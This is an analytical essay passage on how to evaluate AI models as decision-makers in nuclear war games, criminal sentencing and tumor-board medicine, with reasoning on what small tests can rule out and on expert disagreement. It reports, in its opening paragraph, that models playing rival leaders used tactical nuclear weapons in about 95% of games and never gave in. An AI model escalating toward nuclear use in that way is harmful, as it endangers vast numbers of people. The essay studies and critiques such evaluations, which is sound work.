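In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. The fighting included tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline than in games with one.

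Payne's games had no human players, so the results can't show whether models escalate more readily than experts do. A human baseline would also help separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the game's rules, which might push anyone toward escalation. But matching experts in a war game would not mean matching leaders in a real crisis. The experts know that nobody will die, which might make them more reckless or more willing to carry out a threat that they would abandon in reality.

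### What a small test can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases. Its chance of passing n independent cases without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

If a model passes all n test cases, the highest failure rate consistent with that score at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. A model that passes 300 cases could still fail up to about 1% of the time. For 31 cases, the number of judges in the war crimes experiment, the limit would be about 9%. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

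A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for recommendations that a tumor board will check. It is much harder to accept in nuclear crises, where a system with that rate would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the ones the model will meet. If ten war games are each run 30 times, but the scenario determines whether the model fails, the 300 results count as only ten independent cases, and the failure rate on new scenarios could be as high as 26%. GPT-5's perfect score comes from versions of a single car accident, so it is good evidence about that kind of legal question but weak evidence about the rest of a judge's work. The developer can test only the crises she has thought of, and the unforeseen ones may be the most dangerous.

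Small tests are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. One clearly unacceptable decision in a realistic scenario may be enough to reject a system, even if the developer tried only a few scenarios.

Failures are hard to count when experts disagree. If a failure is any answer other than the clinicians' most common one, GPT-4 failed five of the 11 biopsy questions and the average clinician failed 5.4. If a failure is an answer that no clinician gave, no model failed any question, because at least three clinicians chose each option. A developer could set a standard between these, such as counting an answer as a failure if fewer than 5% of specialists would give it, but would need a large panel to apply it. If 5% of specialists favor an answer, there is a 36% chance that nobody on a panel of 20 will give it.

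Tumor boards raise the same problem. Liu and colleagues note that different boards can disagree about the same patient, so comparing the model with a single board doesn't show which of its disagreements are within the normal range between boards. Sending the same cases to a second board would provide a human baseline. If the two boards agreed on only 75% of patients, a model that agreed with one of them on 70% would be doing nearly as well as the other board.

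### When a departure may be an improvement

If professionals disagree about identical cases that have a best answer, some of them must have missed it, and a model that disagrees with them might be closer to it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes this argument about sentencing. The researchers compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers take this as a sign that suitably prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

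A model's closeness to the judges' average is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by 2 years, so it is closer than the judges typically are. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges by an average of 2.8. The result would support the model only if the judges' average were close to the right sentence, which the study can't establish.

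Consistency also changes who suffers from an error. A harsh judge affects only the defendants who come before her, but if every court used the same harsh model, its bias would affect every defendant. Fairness is still a good reason to want less variation, since a sentence should not depend on which judge is available.

In the bail studies, researchers could compare judges with an algorithm by checking what defendants did after release. Sentencing has no comparable outcome to check, because people disagree about what a sentence should achieve.

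The law itself sometimes provides a standard for evaluating decisions. Wyoming's rule leaves little discretion over which state's law applies, so GPT-5's decisions under it look better than the judges' where the two differ. Ignoring how sympathetic a defendant seems is also easy to justify, since courts are supposed to treat people equally. Posner and Saran reply that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad decision. Law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, and in his lecture Posner asks whether anyone would want students as judges.

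This reply works better when judges exercise discretion openly. If a judge explains that a rule would produce an unjust result, a higher court can examine her reasons. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so nobody reading their opinions could have challenged that influence. A model's written reasons may be no more reliable than theirs.

In medicine, researchers can follow patients to see what happened, and Liu and colleagues recommend measuring survival, side effects and quality of life as well as agreement with the board. If patients who received the model's stronger treatment lived longer, the board might have been too cautious. But the comparison would not settle how much extra life makes the side effects worthwhile, and the patient has a better claim to decide that than the board or the model.

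No such follow-up is possible for a nuclear crisis. A model that was more restrained than the experts might prevent a war, or it might encourage an opponent to attack, and a war game can't show which would happen in reality.

Posner and Saran conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges without trying to reproduce their judgment in full. Whether this would improve decisions depends on how judges respond to the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that algorithmic risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Little evidence exists on when those overrides help.
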